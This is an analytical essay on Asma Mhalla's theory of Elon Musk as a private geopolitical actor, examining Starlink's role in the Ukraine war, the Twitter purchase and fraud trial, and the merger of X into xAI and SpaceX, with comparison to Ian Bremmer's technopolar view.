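# Asma Mhalla on Elon Musk, Starlink and X as private geopolitical power

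## Who Asma Mhalla is and how she explains Musk's power

Asma Mhalla is a French-Tunisian political scientist who studies how states and the largest technology companies share power. Since 2022 her main example has been Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla and controls the social network X, formerly Twitter. Musk has supplied satellite communications to an army at war through SpaceX, and through X he has run a forum where politicians, journalists and investors speak publicly. In 2025 he also took a role inside the US government. Mhalla argued in 2022 that the American technology giants work as extensions of the American state, which has final authority over them, at least for the time being. She therefore disagreed with the view, common among commentators, that Musk is a state unto himself.

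### Career and main works

Mhalla studied at ESCP Business School and worked in investment banking until 2016, when she left because of illness and began reading about digital policy. According to *Asma Mhalla*, a speaker page from the conference organiser Les Rencontres Économiques, she later earned a doctorate at the EHESS, a French graduate school for the social sciences, and she advises governments on technology policy. She does research at the political anthropology laboratory run jointly by the EHESS and the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and teaches at Sciences Po and the École polytechnique. Polytechnique Insights' *Asma Mhalla* also lists teaching at a Columbia University centre.

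Her biographies differ slightly on her position in 2026. Her American publisher, Seven Stories Press, describes her on its page *Asma Mhalla* as "currently" a research fellow at New York University. Her Substack profile, also titled *Asma Mhalla*, puts a visiting fellowship there in the past tense, so the Paris laboratory is probably her main base again. She also writes a newsletter, *Dangerous Ideas*. In September 2026 she was touring Madrid, Milan and Brussels, and in *WHAT IF THE FUTURE DOES NOT NEED YOU ?* (2026) she described being asked about artificial intelligence, European sovereignty and the far right.

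Mhalla sets out her account of Musk in three texts. The first is an essay, "Musk 3T", which the European review *Le Grand Continent* published on 18 October 2022, a few days before Musk completed his purchase of Twitter. The Latin American journal *Nueva Sociedad* reprinted it in Spanish in issue 302, as *Musk 3t* (2022). The essay is short and openly speculative in places, and it contains nearly every idea about Musk that she developed later.

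The second text is a book, *Technopolitique*, subtitled "how technology makes soldiers of us". Its French publisher, Seuil, released it on 23 February 2024, according to the press release (Seuil, *Technopolitique*, 2024). A part of the second chapter called "the Musk system" fills about a dozen pages of the Italian edition, *Tecnopolitica*. In the introduction, Mhalla describes the book as a necessarily subjective political vision and warns that it is not an expert's technical study.

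Seuil published Mhalla's second book, *Cyberpunk*, in September 2025. It is about the convergence of the technology industry and the White House under Donald Trump's second presidency. It has sold more than 50,000 copies in France, according to Seven Stories Press' *Cyberpunk*, and the English translation is due on 9 March 2027, according to Apple Books' *Cyberpunk* (2027). In a scholarly review, Erika Pirić (2025) found the book closer to a philosophical essay on the spirit of the age than to an empirical study. The same caution applies to all three texts, because Mhalla proposes ways of seeing a relationship and seldom says what evidence would show her to be wrong.

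### BigTech, BigState and total technology

Mhalla uses four of her terms more narrowly than newspapers do, and she has changed how she uses two of them over time.

Mhalla defines BigTech, her name for the largest technology companies, by their hybridity rather than their size. In the 2022 essay she calls them hybrid actors because they are at once private companies, geopolitical actors and sometimes public spaces. In *Du bon usage de la technologie*, an interview with Politique Internationale, she explained that a company becomes hybrid when it starts to act in politics, diplomacy and war, and when the state comes to need it as a supplier for its own daily functioning. Selling in many markets is not enough, since old-fashioned conglomerates also do that.

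Mhalla pairs BigTech with the BigState, a word she reserves for states that work closely with BigTech and, "above all", make massive use of technological tools in their power politics. The United States and China both qualify, and in the same interview she describes their models as very similar. She does distinguish them on surveillance. In the states she calls techno-authoritarian (Russia, China and, in some respects, India), governments push surveillance to the limit, whereas countries such as France still have safeguards. But the temptation to do the same exists everywhere, because technology has made mass surveillance cheap.

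Mhalla uses "technopolitics" to mean the study of the large political and ideological systems that form around technology. The word's earlier meaning was more optimistic. As she recounts in *Tecnopolitica*, English-speaking writers began using it around 2010 for citizens who organise politically through digital tools, especially social networks. She argues that the field has to borrow from law, economics, philosophy and international relations because no single discipline can cover a subject as mixed as BigTech. She also insists that criticising technology is different from fearing it.

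The last term, total technology, is the most ambitious. In her 2024 book, Mhalla defines it as the idea that technology carries a complete political and ideological project through its drive for unlimited power and control, and she uses it to describe a whole century. In the 2022 essay, she used the phrase more narrowly, for Musk's own conception of technology, a mix of libertarian belief and faith in technical solutions. A project that belongs to technology itself is much harder to attribute to anyone, or to refute, than an ideology that can be looked for in what one man says and does.

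### Why Musk, and not Microsoft

Musk made a fortune at the payments company PayPal, alongside the investor Peter Thiel, and from 2002 turned to ventures that combine new technology with heavy industry. SpaceX builds rockets and operates Starlink, a network of low-orbit satellites that provides internet access. Tesla makes electric cars and needs the Chinese market. Neuralink develops brain implants, and the Boring Company digs tunnels and has also sold perfume and flamethrowers.

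Mhalla says that Microsoft, Palantir (which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services) and Google also help shape the American role in the world, but are "much less noisy" about it than Musk. She thinks Musk makes this role more visible. A cloud contract between Microsoft and a ministry gets little attention outside the trade press, while each of Musk's posts stirs the media and politicians for some hours. For her, he symbolizes a new division of power between companies and states more than any other Silicon Valley boss does. In the Politique Internationale interview, she added that audiences, and not only journalists, now receive his statements as they would a ruler's. In the same interview, she also mentioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who made what she called a diplomatic world tour in 2023, and Thiel, who she said helped the alt-right take root in part of the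 Silicon Valley elite.

Mhalla sets out to reconstruct Musk's political agenda from his most controversial Twitter posts, reading them for principles. But Musk posts to provoke, so a given post may have no doctrine behind it, and Mhalla concedes in the same essay that nobody could know the real motives for his manoeuvres during the Twitter takeover. This makes her reading of his beliefs less reliable than her reading of his conduct.

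Mhalla calls Musk a right-wing anarchist in the "chemically purest" form. In English, anarchism is usually associated with the left, but she means someone who despises institutions and enjoys defying them, has no wish for equality, and mixes libertarianism with neoconservatism. She describes him as a jollier version of the Joker, Batman's enemy, who mocks the authorities and enjoys testing how much the system will bear.

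Mhalla has repeatedly argued against laughing Musk off, even though the comparison might suggest that one can. In a February 2024 interview with *Madame Figaro*, she said that people must take him seriously as a leading geopolitical actor, not a clown. Her reason, given in the essay, is that the noise around him hides a structure, and that quick verdicts on him as a hero or a villain help keep it hidden.

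### The three Ts

Mhalla calls that structure the Musk system, or "Musk-3T", after three elements that begin with the same letter.

Economic trolling is the use of provocative public posts to move markets and wear down company boards and regulators. Mhalla argues that Trump brought post-truth politics to Twitter and that Musk extended it to business, where even countable facts, such as the number of fake accounts on a platform, became matters of opinion.

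In 2022, Mhalla used "total technology" to mean the ambition to own the infrastructure through which people connect and to offer it as the answer to almost any problem. Her two examples were the Starlink satellites and Musk's plan to turn Twitter into an app for everything. She thinks the two together would amount to a global panopticon, a term taken from a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell.

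The third T, technopolitics, is Musk's role in power relations between states. He is a private businessman whose company serves American foreign policy, but his public statements can conflict with that policy.

The 2024 book keeps this scheme, with headings in its table of contents on trolling, the total conception of technology, and a technopolitics that mirrors the American BigState. It adds a heading between the second and third, on Musk and the overturning of the hierarchy of norms, the legal principle that lower rules must give way to higher ones. This addition is in tension with her claim that the state has the last word through law.

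### An auxiliary of the state

That claim is central to her 2022 argument. Mhalla places the technology giants on a "functional continuum" with their home state, meaning that company and government perform parts of the same work and the company's power adds to the government's. She writes that people in public debate are too quick to call these companies "parallel states", which would make them separate rivals of the state. She calls the American giants more or less powerful auxiliaries in a cyberspace that armies now dominate.

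Mhalla argues that the government is the senior partner because techno-industrial power is not quite the same as institutional and political power. SpaceX can put thousands of satellites into orbit, but it cannot pass a law or levy a tax. The title of the sixth chapter of *Technopolitique*, which says that might is not always power, draws on the French distinction between *puissance* (might) and *pouvoir* (the power to govern). The state can use its power against a company through the law or through financial pressure, under which she lists subsidies, government orders and taxes.

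From this she concludes that American sovereignty is being rearranged, not diluted. The state keeps supreme authority, while the means of exercising it are now partly in private hands. But in an undated interview, Souveraine Tech's *L'État n'est plus stratège depuis longtemps mais fait du management de programme technocratique*, she declined to define sovereignty as supreme power and called it a people's capacity to govern itself under agreed rules. By that standard the continuum looks much less reassuring, because a government may fully control its contractors while voters cannot see what the two have agreed. Mhalla raises the question of democratic transparency in the essay.

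Mhalla applies the idea most boldly to Taiwan. In October 2022 Musk suggested in the *Financial Times* that the island become a special administrative zone under Beijing's control. Three days later, by her account, China rewarded him with tax credits that made Teslas cheaper to buy there. Mhalla allows that Musk may simply have acted out of self-interest, but she also suggests another explanation. The remark of a "private citizen" does Washington little harm and strengthens Musk's position in China, which lets the United States keep a small foothold there through him. But the same position gives Beijing a way to put economic pressure on an American company, and Mhalla asks whether Musk is an outlaw or a Trojan horse.

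She rightly calls this a hypothesis. The tax break followed the remark, but that does not show that the remark caused it, and she cites no evidence that anyone in Washington wanted Musk to speak. The example also exposes a weakness in the general idea, because if a statement that pleases Beijing can count as a service to the United States, it is hard to think of anything Musk might say that would place him outside the continuum.

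The financial argument is easier to test, because if it is right, a government can bring Musk into line by threatening his income. Mhalla herself provides some evidence against it. She describes how the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, fined Musk in 2018 over a misleading post about Tesla and required lawyers to vet his later ones. The fine was trivial beside his wealth, she writes, and nobody examined his posts any more closely than before. She also sees Musk and the Pentagon as co-dependent, since he needs its money and it needs services that he has made himself the one to provide. Without another supplier, the Pentagon cannot easily threaten to leave. Mhalla therefore wants the state to spread its contracts among more companies, so that it has a fallback if one provider fails, and to gain some control over the internal governance of the companies it cannot do without. Both proposals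 assume that the state may find it difficult in practice to use the final authority it has by law.

The government's leverage over Musk can also weaken as he finds other customers. SpaceX now has an artificial intelligence business and rents data-centre capacity to rivals including Anthropic and Google, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). This income does not depend on government purchases, although the law still applies to it.

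Mhalla may have changed her view on this point since 2022. *Technopolitique* still has a section on the functional continuum between BigTech and BigState, and Seuil's press release for it describes a new two-headed Leviathan, a reference to Thomas Hobbes's image of the sovereign state. Seven Stories Press, however, presents *Cyberpunk* as arguing that BigTech "constitutes a parallel sovereignty", which is close to the phrase she had rejected. That wording is the publisher's, and Pirić's review describes a growing closeness between industry and the executive rather than two rival powers. The 2022 essay had left room for a change of mind, since Mhalla wrote only that Musk was not fundamentally obstructing American interests "for now" and would not vouch for later.

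## Starlink in Ukraine: a private company in a war

Mhalla drew most of her conclusions about Musk and the American state from one case, the satellite internet service that SpaceX provides to Ukraine. When she wrote about it in October 2022, the war was nearly eight months old and some of Musk's actions in it were still secret.

### How the network works and why the army needed it

A Starlink customer connects through a terminal, a dish about the size of a pizza box that exchanges radio signals with a satellite a few hundred miles overhead. Traditional communications satellites orbit much higher, which makes their connections slower. But a low satellite soon passes out of the terminal's view and has to hand the connection to the one behind it, so the network needs thousands. By July 2025 SpaceX had more than 7,900 in orbit, about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Reuters.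 The satellites pass data to each other and to ground stations, which connect to the internet. Having so many of them also makes the network harder to jam or attack.

SpaceX knows the location, movement and altitude of every Starlink terminal, experts told the New York Times for a 2023 investigation reprinted by the Deccan Herald. The company can use this information to switch service on or off by area (geofencing). It can also block a single terminal, or disconnect any terminal that moves above a chosen speed, which stops drones but leaves a hospital's dish working. Soldiers who lose their connection may not be able to tell whether SpaceX, the enemy or a technical fault is responsible.

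Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink almost at once. As Russia invaded in February 2022, a cyberattack knocked out the Viasat satellite system that Ukrainian troops had been using. Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, publicly asked Musk for help on 26 February, and Musk answered ten hours later that the service was active. Starlink let artillery crews, commanders and drone pilots watch the same footage while they talked to one another. Soldiers said the time between finding a target and hitting it had fallen from nearly 20 minutes to about one minute. By April 2025 Kyiv had received more than 50,000 terminals, of which Poland had bought roughly half.

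### The dispute over the bill

Mhalla writes that SpaceX sent Starlink at the Ukrainian government's request and with the American administration's approval, and the record supports her. SpaceX was discussing Starlink for Ukraine with US officials before the invasion, according to documents that Reuters reviewed. Wall (2022) reported in *What's going on with Elon Musk, SpaceX's Starlink and Ukraine?* that the company and the US Agency for International Development had jointly delivered about 5,000 terminals by early April 2022.

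Her account of what followed is less accurate. She says Musk told CNN in an interview on 14 October that SpaceX could not go on paying, and she cites a letter from SpaceX to the Pentagon for a cost of 20 million dollars a month. CNN's story, Marquardt's *Musk’s SpaceX says it can no longer pay for critical satellite services*, was based on leaked documents, not an interview, and SpaceX declined to comment. The company had written to the Pentagon on 8 September, asking for 124 million dollars for the rest of 2022 and estimating the next twelve months at close to 400 million, or about 33 million a month.

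The figure of 20 million comes from Musk's posts. On 14 October he wrote, "Burn is approaching ~$20M/month" (Fortune, 2022). That was what SpaceX said it was losing. The larger sum in the letter was what SpaceX wanted the Pentagon to pay, and it was based on prices SpaceX had set itself. The company valued its best service at 4,500 dollars a month per terminal, although most terminals in Ukraine were on a 500-dollar plan. Other governments and donors had already paid some or all of the price of about 85% of the terminals, and about 30% of the connection charges.

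Mhalla therefore understated the request by about 40%. If anything, the correction helps her argument, because a company that asks for more than its losses looks like a supplier bargaining with a customer who has no alternative.

The public quarrel lasted three days. On 15 October Musk wrote that SpaceX would keep funding the Ukrainian government for free, and on 17 October he said that SpaceX had withdrawn its request. Mhalla's essay came out the next day and does not mention the reversal.

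The episode frightened Pentagon officials, one of whom told the New Yorker that Musk could turn Starlink off "at any given moment", according to the excerpt in Rose Law Group Reporter's *Elon Musk's Shadow Rule* (2023). About 1,300 terminals stopped working late in 2022, when Ukraine could not pay the monthly fee of 2,500 dollars per terminal. In June 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy 400 to 500 new terminals with service, on terms that let it decide where in Ukraine they would work. The research firm Quilty Space puts the Pentagon's agreement with SpaceX for Ukraine at 537 million dollars.

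### Mhalla's three lessons

Mhalla's first lesson is that Musk and the Pentagon depend on each other, and the 2023 contract fits this view. But SpaceX was less exposed than those who relied on it. It could wait eight months for its contract, while a Ukrainian unit could lose a battle in the hours its terminals were down.

The second lesson is that BigTech now has a fully geopolitical role. Other governments saw Starlink that way. At least nine countries raised the service with American officials in the 18 months before the New York Times investigation, and some questioned Musk's power over it. Taiwan hesitated to use it because Tesla makes so many of its cars in Shanghai. Washington has also helped the company expand. Alina Utrata's *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes leaked State Department documents in which officials were told to press for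 satellite licences during trade talks. Lesotho granted Starlink a licence after President Trump had imposed 50% tariffs on the country. This fits Mhalla's account of a company that extends its government's reach.

Her third lesson concerns dual-use technology, which serves both civilians and armies. A Starlink terminal can connect a school or guide a bomb, so someone has to decide which uses to allow, and in 2022 SpaceX did. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use the service "for offensive purposes" and had taken steps to prevent it. Attack and defence are hard to separate when an army is trying to recover its own territory. Dual use also puts the civilian network at risk. Russia warned the United Nations in September 2022 that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might become a legitimate target.

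### What she would do about it

The first of Mhalla's three remedies is public control over how critical companies are governed. She wants a clear division of roles between state and company, and new forms of oversight because she thinks most existing institutions are obsolete, but she does not say what the new oversight would look like. Utrata doubts that stronger state oversight would be enough. She wants to democratise the corporations themselves, so that chief executives could no longer run them like small monarchies, but she is even less specific about who would get a vote.

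The second remedy is to separate military from civilian uses, with their own rules on control and confidentiality and with funding that the public can trace. Mhalla calls the confusion over who had paid for Starlink symptomatic. SpaceX and the Pentagon have since partly separated the two uses. SpaceX introduced Starshield, a more secure version of the service for governments, in 2022, and the June 2023 deal gave the Pentagon a say over coverage. Funding is still hard to trace because neither side has disclosed the contract's terms.

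The third is to have more than one supplier, in case a provider fails for industrial or "personal" reasons. "Personal" is presumably aimed at Musk. Governments agree with Mhalla but have been slow to act. The European Union set aside 2.4 billion euros in 2022 for its own constellation. In 2025 Starlink's largest low-orbit competitor, OneWeb, had about 650 satellites, and an analyst at the consultancy Novaspace told Reuters that no existing system could replace Starlink. Poland pays for several systems at once, which its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, defended by saying that in wartime "you want redundancy".

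### Kherson and Crimea

The strongest evidence against Mhalla's claim that Washington has the last word is an event from about three weeks before she published. In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, in the south. According to three people whom Reuters interviewed for its July 2025 investigation, Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson and part of Donetsk province. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

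Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav "failed" as a result. Ukraine later retook Beryslav and Kherson. One witness remembered the outage lasting several hours and another several days. Marquardt had already reported in October 2022 that service had failed along the whole front on 30 September, but Musk's order had not been reported before.

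SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk did not reply to the agency, though he had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." Three consistent sources, and outages that others noticed at the time, make the report credible. The motive is less certain. The sources thought Musk feared Russian nuclear retaliation, a fear that some senior American officials shared and had discussed with him in the preceding weeks.

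Musk made the decision, and Washington probably could not have overruled him quickly. The Pentagon was not paying SpaceX for Starlink in Ukraine at the time and had no contract to enforce. Colin Kahl, an under-secretary of defence, telephoned Musk on 7 October and argued that Ukrainians would suffer if the service stopped. On 18 October, the day Mhalla's essay appeared, the Pentagon's press secretary told reporters that a company's actions in any part of the world are up to that company. American law may have offered ways to compel SpaceX, but there is no report that anyone tried them.

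The Crimea episode is better known, but many accounts of it are still wrong. Musk said that Starlink had no coverage near Crimea and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it there, because SpaceX would otherwise have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He was responding to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, which said he had switched off coverage to stop a Ukrainian naval drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Isaacson conceded that his version was flawed, but Utrata's essay, written two years later, still says Musk disabled the service during a planned attack.

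The correction may be incomplete. In *Elon Musk Moves Against the Russians in Ukraine* (Shuster, 2026), Ivan Lukashevych, the general who led the operation for Ukraine's security service, says that two of his agents had earlier carried a terminal past Crimea on a commercial ship and that it "worked perfectly". During the raid, the leading drone boat lost its connection about 40 nautical miles from the target, and two more boats lost theirs at the same line. His account and Musk's could both be partly true if coverage reached some of the sea route but stopped short of the port, or if SpaceX had moved the boundary since the test. Either way, Musk refused to provide the service, and the raid failed. Shuster writes that the US military had worked with the Ukrainians on the plan, which makes this a worse case for Mhalla than Kherson.

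A weaker version of Mhalla's claim still holds. Contracts and laws take months to work, though the 2023 deal did give the Pentagon control over some terminals. But a decision that an engineer carries out the same day can determine the outcome of a battle. In the autumn of 2022, the state may have had final legal authority, but that authority came too late to help the troops at Beryslav.

### The 2026 restrictions

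Russian forces were also using Starlink, although SpaceX has no licence to operate in Russia. According to Khimich (2026), in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, they had relied on it for battlefield communications since at least the end of 2023 and began using it to guide drones on a large scale in December 2025. In late January a Russian drone flew into Kyiv's government district, and Fedorov, by then defence minister, took evidence of Russian use to Musk.

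SpaceX first cut off any terminal moving above a set speed, which grounded Ukrainian drones as well. Since 2 February, a terminal in Ukraine has worked only if its identifiers are on a whitelist that the Ukrainian authorities compile and SpaceX enforces. The effect was large. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces had retaken more than 400 square kilometres in a month, and President Zelensky said they were exploiting Russia's communication problems.

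Kyiv asked for the whitelist and Musk agreed to it. A person familiar with the work told Shuster it was "a political decision from Elon for sure", and nobody describes a role for Washington. The US government could perhaps have objected, but it had no obvious reason to. The delay is more awkward for Mhalla. Russia used an American company's network for about two years against a country that the United States was arming before Musk cut off its access, though SpaceX's staff wrote the whitelist software in roughly a day.

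The whitelist did not solve the problem of dual use. Khimich reports that a Russian agent registered more than 1,000 terminals. He argues that a service sold freely to civilians cannot reliably keep out hostile users, so governments must either restrict civilian purchases or accept the risk. This is a serious objection to Mhalla's second remedy, because separate military terminals protect the army's own service but do not stop an enemy from buying civilian ones.

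The question of who controls the service came up again overnight on 13–14 October, when Ukrainian units lost Starshield connections on fast-moving platforms, including the interceptor drones they use against Russian drones. Musk answered complaints by saying that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president), according to Meduza's *‘Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government.’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two American officials and a Western one told Reuters the order to limit Starshield had come from inside the White House. At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop striking Russian oil refineries.

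The administration gave other explanations. According to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026), a senior official denied that Trump had made any such request, and the White House cited a "technical malfunction". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then suggested that SpaceX could impose limits under its own terms of service, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the company decided on Starlink access. Two senators cited these statements together in a 13 November letter to Musk, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) published.

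The senators wrote because the problem had returned the day before. Zelensky said a speed limit of 100 miles per hour was keeping interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered drones (Bellini, *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine*, 2026). SpaceX said it had changed nothing (EconoTimes, *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits*, 2026).

The October Reuters account seems the most likely, since it rests on three officials and agrees with what Musk said in public. If it is right, the American state used a private company's network to put pressure on an ally, as Mhalla said it could, without telling the public, or apparently Congress, who had given the order. Her concern about democratic transparency applies here to the government at least as much as to the company.

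### Mhalla and Bremmer

Ian Bremmer, the American political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, draws the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. In 2021 he announced a "technopolar moment", in which a few large technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) argues that these companies are powerful because they rule a digital space that governments do not control and supply a growing share of the infrastructure that economies and governments need. Starlink is an example of such infrastructure. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) calls the Crimea refusal "technopolarity" in action, because a private citizen had stopped a military operation that an elected government wanted.

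Bremmer and Mhalla agree that these companies are geopolitical actors, but they differ over what happens when a company and its home state want different things. Kherson and Crimea support Bremmer's view, and so does the whitelist, since Ukraine's defence minister had to appeal to a businessman for a measure that helped to move the front line. But the two cases from 2022 are weaker evidence than they seem, because American officials were divided or worried about escalation themselves, and there is no record of a direct order that Musk defied. Bremmer writes that the Pentagon pleaded with Musk over Crimea and failed, but that would still not be an order.

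Mhalla's view is stronger on the original deployment, the 2023 contract and, if the officials who spoke to Reuters are right, the Starshield limits. In February 2025, one of Trump's envoys reportedly warned Ukraine that it could lose Starlink unless it gave way in talks with Washington. This also fits her view, because such a warning makes sense only if the government can expect the company to comply. Zelensky said he did not know how true the reports were.

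By August 2026 Ukraine was seeking permission to use Starlink over Russian territory. Zelensky said that his defence ministry had asked for Trump's approval, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. 24 Канал's *Для ударов по России* (2026) reported that Fedorov was also negotiating with Musk himself.

Bremmer has also moved closer to Mhalla. In 2025 he no longer expected companies simply to displace states, and he described a fusion of the two that resembles her two-headed Leviathan. He thinks technologists increasingly steer US policy for their own ends. The Starshield episode is hard to reconcile with this view, because Musk publicly disowned the decision and had no obvious interest in it. The senators asked SpaceX to preserve the contract, which would show who has the authority to limit the service, and to answer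 their questions by 30 November.

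## Twitter and X: markets, public speech and the everything app

Starlink gave Musk power because the Ukrainian army had no alternative to it, but economic trolling, the first of Mhalla's three Ts, requires only a Twitter account. A post moves a share price, which puts pressure on directors and regulators. She bases this on two episodes, from 2018 and 2022. Juries have since considered both and reached different verdicts.

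### The Tesla post

In August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private by buying out its public shareholders at $420 a share, and that he had "funding secured". The deal never happened. Mhalla writes that he meant to do it if the share price reached $420, but that was the price he was offering to pay.

Mhalla argues that a post by Musk can move the stock market because technology companies have the highest valuations on it, and an irrational market could in theory collapse over a single message. The SEC fined Musk and ordered that his posts be vetted, but his behaviour changed so little that she calls the regulator defenceless.

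She leaves out part of the penalty. Under the settlement the SEC announced in September 2018, Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million, and Musk gave up the chairmanship of Tesla's board for three years while remaining chief executive. Losing the chair was a real penalty, but it did not stop him posting, so her main point still holds. Tesla's investors sued over the same post, but a San Francisco jury cleared Musk in 2023, according to the Associated Press's *Jury finds Elon Musk misled investors during Twitter purchase* (2026).

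### The count of fake accounts

Mhalla's main example is Musk's purchase of Twitter. Its board accepted his offer of $44 billion, or $54.20 a share, on 25 April 2022. On 13 May Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he had details showing that fake and spam accounts were less than 5% of the total, the figure Twitter gave in its regulatory filings. Twitter's shares fell by nearly 10% that day, according to Daily Journal's *Elon Musk liable for securities fraud over Twitter posts* (2026). On 17 May he wrote that the true proportion could be far above 20%, and that the deal could not go forward until Twitter proved its figure. The share price later dropped below $33.

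Mhalla says the first post opened a psychological war with the board, but she does not explain how a lower Twitter share price would have helped Musk. Investors who later sued him argued that he wanted to push the price down so that he could renegotiate or escape the deal. He had agreed to sell Tesla shares to pay for Twitter, and because Tesla's price had fallen since the announcement, he would have had to sell more shares than he had planned.

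Musk and Twitter accused each other of lying about the number of fake accounts, and neither could prove its own figure. When Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, posted a long explanation of the company's method, Musk replied with a poop emoji, which Twitter later filed as evidence against him. This dispute is Mhalla's main evidence for a "post-truth economy", in which figures become opinions, and she compares it to the "alternative facts" of Trump's first presidency. She writes that investors can meanwhile lose millions and the company under attack becomes harder to run. American politicians openly asked whether the SEC was still fit for its job, and Mhalla concluded that Wall Street was losing control of the market.

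Mhalla was right that the two sides would not agree on a number. In March 2026, Musk was still testifying that Twitter's leaders had lied about it. The jurors in that trial could decide whether Musk's statements had misled investors without counting accounts, and they found that the two posts had. They did not hold him liable for a remark on a podcast because it was an opinion. The jury therefore distinguished misleading statements from opinion in a case about the same posts Mhalla had used to argue that this distinction was disappearing from business.

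### A bluff that failed

Mhalla called the affair a poker bluff. In an essay published on 18 October 2022, she also wrote that the purchase had not gone through because the two sides could not agree on how to count. This was already out of date, because Twitter had sued in Delaware to enforce the contract and Musk had said shortly before the trial that he would go ahead after all. The purchase closed on 28 October, according to The D&O Diary (2026). Musk paid the full 44 billion dollars.

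Musk may still have been bluffing, even though he eventually paid. If he was, Twitter's directors called his bluff by holding him to the contract in a court that could have ordered him to pay. He testified that he paid in full because the Delaware judge was "extremely biased" against him. Whether or not that accusation was fair, it suggests he expected to lose and knew he would have to obey the court. This counts against Mhalla's claim that posts were overwhelming the institutions of the market, but it supports her broader argument that the state has the last word through law.

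Musk's motives, which Mhalla had thought unknowable, are also clearer now. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer refused to throw out the jury's verdict (Reuters, *US judge rejects Elon Musk’s bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict*, 2026). According to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026), he held that the jurors could infer that Musk wanted to leave the deal and used the fake accounts as a pretext, which is close to Mhalla's reading. However, the jury had rejected the larger accusation that Musk ran a "scheme" to defraud investors.

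Breyer also ruled that Musk was not liable for the 17 May post, because the market had not reacted to it and investors had therefore lost nothing. That post made a stronger accusation about fake accounts than the 13 May post, which the investors blamed for an 18% fall over two trading days. But the 13 May post also cast doubt on whether Musk would buy Twitter, and any buyer who did that might have caused a similar fall. This limits Mhalla's theory, because Musk's posts may move markets mainly when they concern something he controls.

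The plaintiffs' lawyers put the damages from the verdict against Musk at about 2.1 billion dollars in one report and 2.6 billion in another, both before Breyer's ruling. Either sum would be at least a hundred times his 2018 SEC fine, but only about 0.3% of a fortune that the Associated Press put at 814 billion dollars. Investors also cannot count on such trials. They have filed more than 7,000 securities class actions since 1995, and The D&O Diary counts fewer than 30 that went to trial. Musk has appealed, according to Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*.

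### The everything app

Mhalla thought Musk bought Twitter as the "first brick" of X, his planned app for everything. The model was WeChat, Tencent's Chinese app for sending messages, paying bills and ordering services. Mhalla expected Musk's version to be a completely closed system. Its services would connect to one another, its algorithms would keep users inside, and the company could collect their data continuously. She thought it might eventually compete with the metaverse, the virtual world that Meta was building.

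Musk renamed Twitter X in 2023. In January 2025 the company announced a payment service, X Money, with Visa as its first partner. Payments are central to WeChat, so this was a step towards the app Mhalla described. But a wallet funded through Visa depends on the existing card network, so it is not a closed system.

X has changed more through mergers than through new services. On 28 March 2025, Musk announced that his artificial intelligence company, xAI, had bought X with shares. The deal valued X at 33 billion dollars, net of 12 billion in debt. He said the two companies would combine their data and models. xAI was already training its chatbot, Grok, on public posts from X.

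SpaceX then announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI, in a deal that combined Grok, X and Starlink, Corbet reported for the Associated Press. SpaceX now controls xAI, which controls X, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Between Prosecution and Federal Juries*.

Mhalla deserves some credit, because one company now owns both of her 2022 examples of total technology, Twitter and Starlink. But shared ownership does not make them one system, and a Starlink customer does not have to use X. She also missed the main reason for joining X to xAI. Her essay, published six weeks before ChatGPT came out, does not mention artificial intelligence. Her point about continuous data collection has held up better than the comparison with the metaverse, because a stream of public conversation is valuable for training language models.

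### The Chinese connection

Mhalla also hypothesized a link between the everything app and China. If Musk kept Beijing's approval, she wrote, X might one day compete with China's technology giants, which the Communist Party had begun to distrust. The party could let him into a controlled part of the market, which would weaken some of those companies and make him more dependent on China. She suggested reading his October 2022 remarks on Taiwan in this light, because she saw his interests in China as extending beyond Tesla to his whole project, including the app.

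The hypothesis depended on Beijing admitting a foreign network for public speech, a much larger concession than a tax credit for electric cars. China had blocked Twitter since 2009, and no evidence has emerged that its leaders considered admitting it. Musk still has contact with both the American and Chinese governments. On 24 September 2026 he attended the state dinner that Trump gave for China's leader, Xi Jinping. His attendance fits Mhalla's milder suggestion that he is useful to both sides, but other technology executives were there too.

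Mhalla writes that, whether or not her hypotheses are credible, the purchase of Twitter was really about conquering "all or part of the world". Almost anything Musk did next could be made to fit that claim. Her forecasts about WeChat and China are more useful because they can be proved wrong.

### Who answers for a post?

Mhalla ends her essay by demanding that opinion leaders take responsibility for their public statements, so that they do not poison debate or create diplomatic situations that nobody can resolve, but she does not propose a rule. She writes that if Musk were Chinese, he would have disappeared for a few weeks for a refresher course, like Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. A democracy cannot do that. A British member of parliament had suggested financial sanctions against Musk, but Mhalla doubted that they would work for long.

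*Technopolitique* adds the idea that Musk overturns the hierarchy of norms. Taken literally, this would mean that X's rules prevail over the laws of the countries where it operates. Proceedings in Brussels and Paris have tested this.

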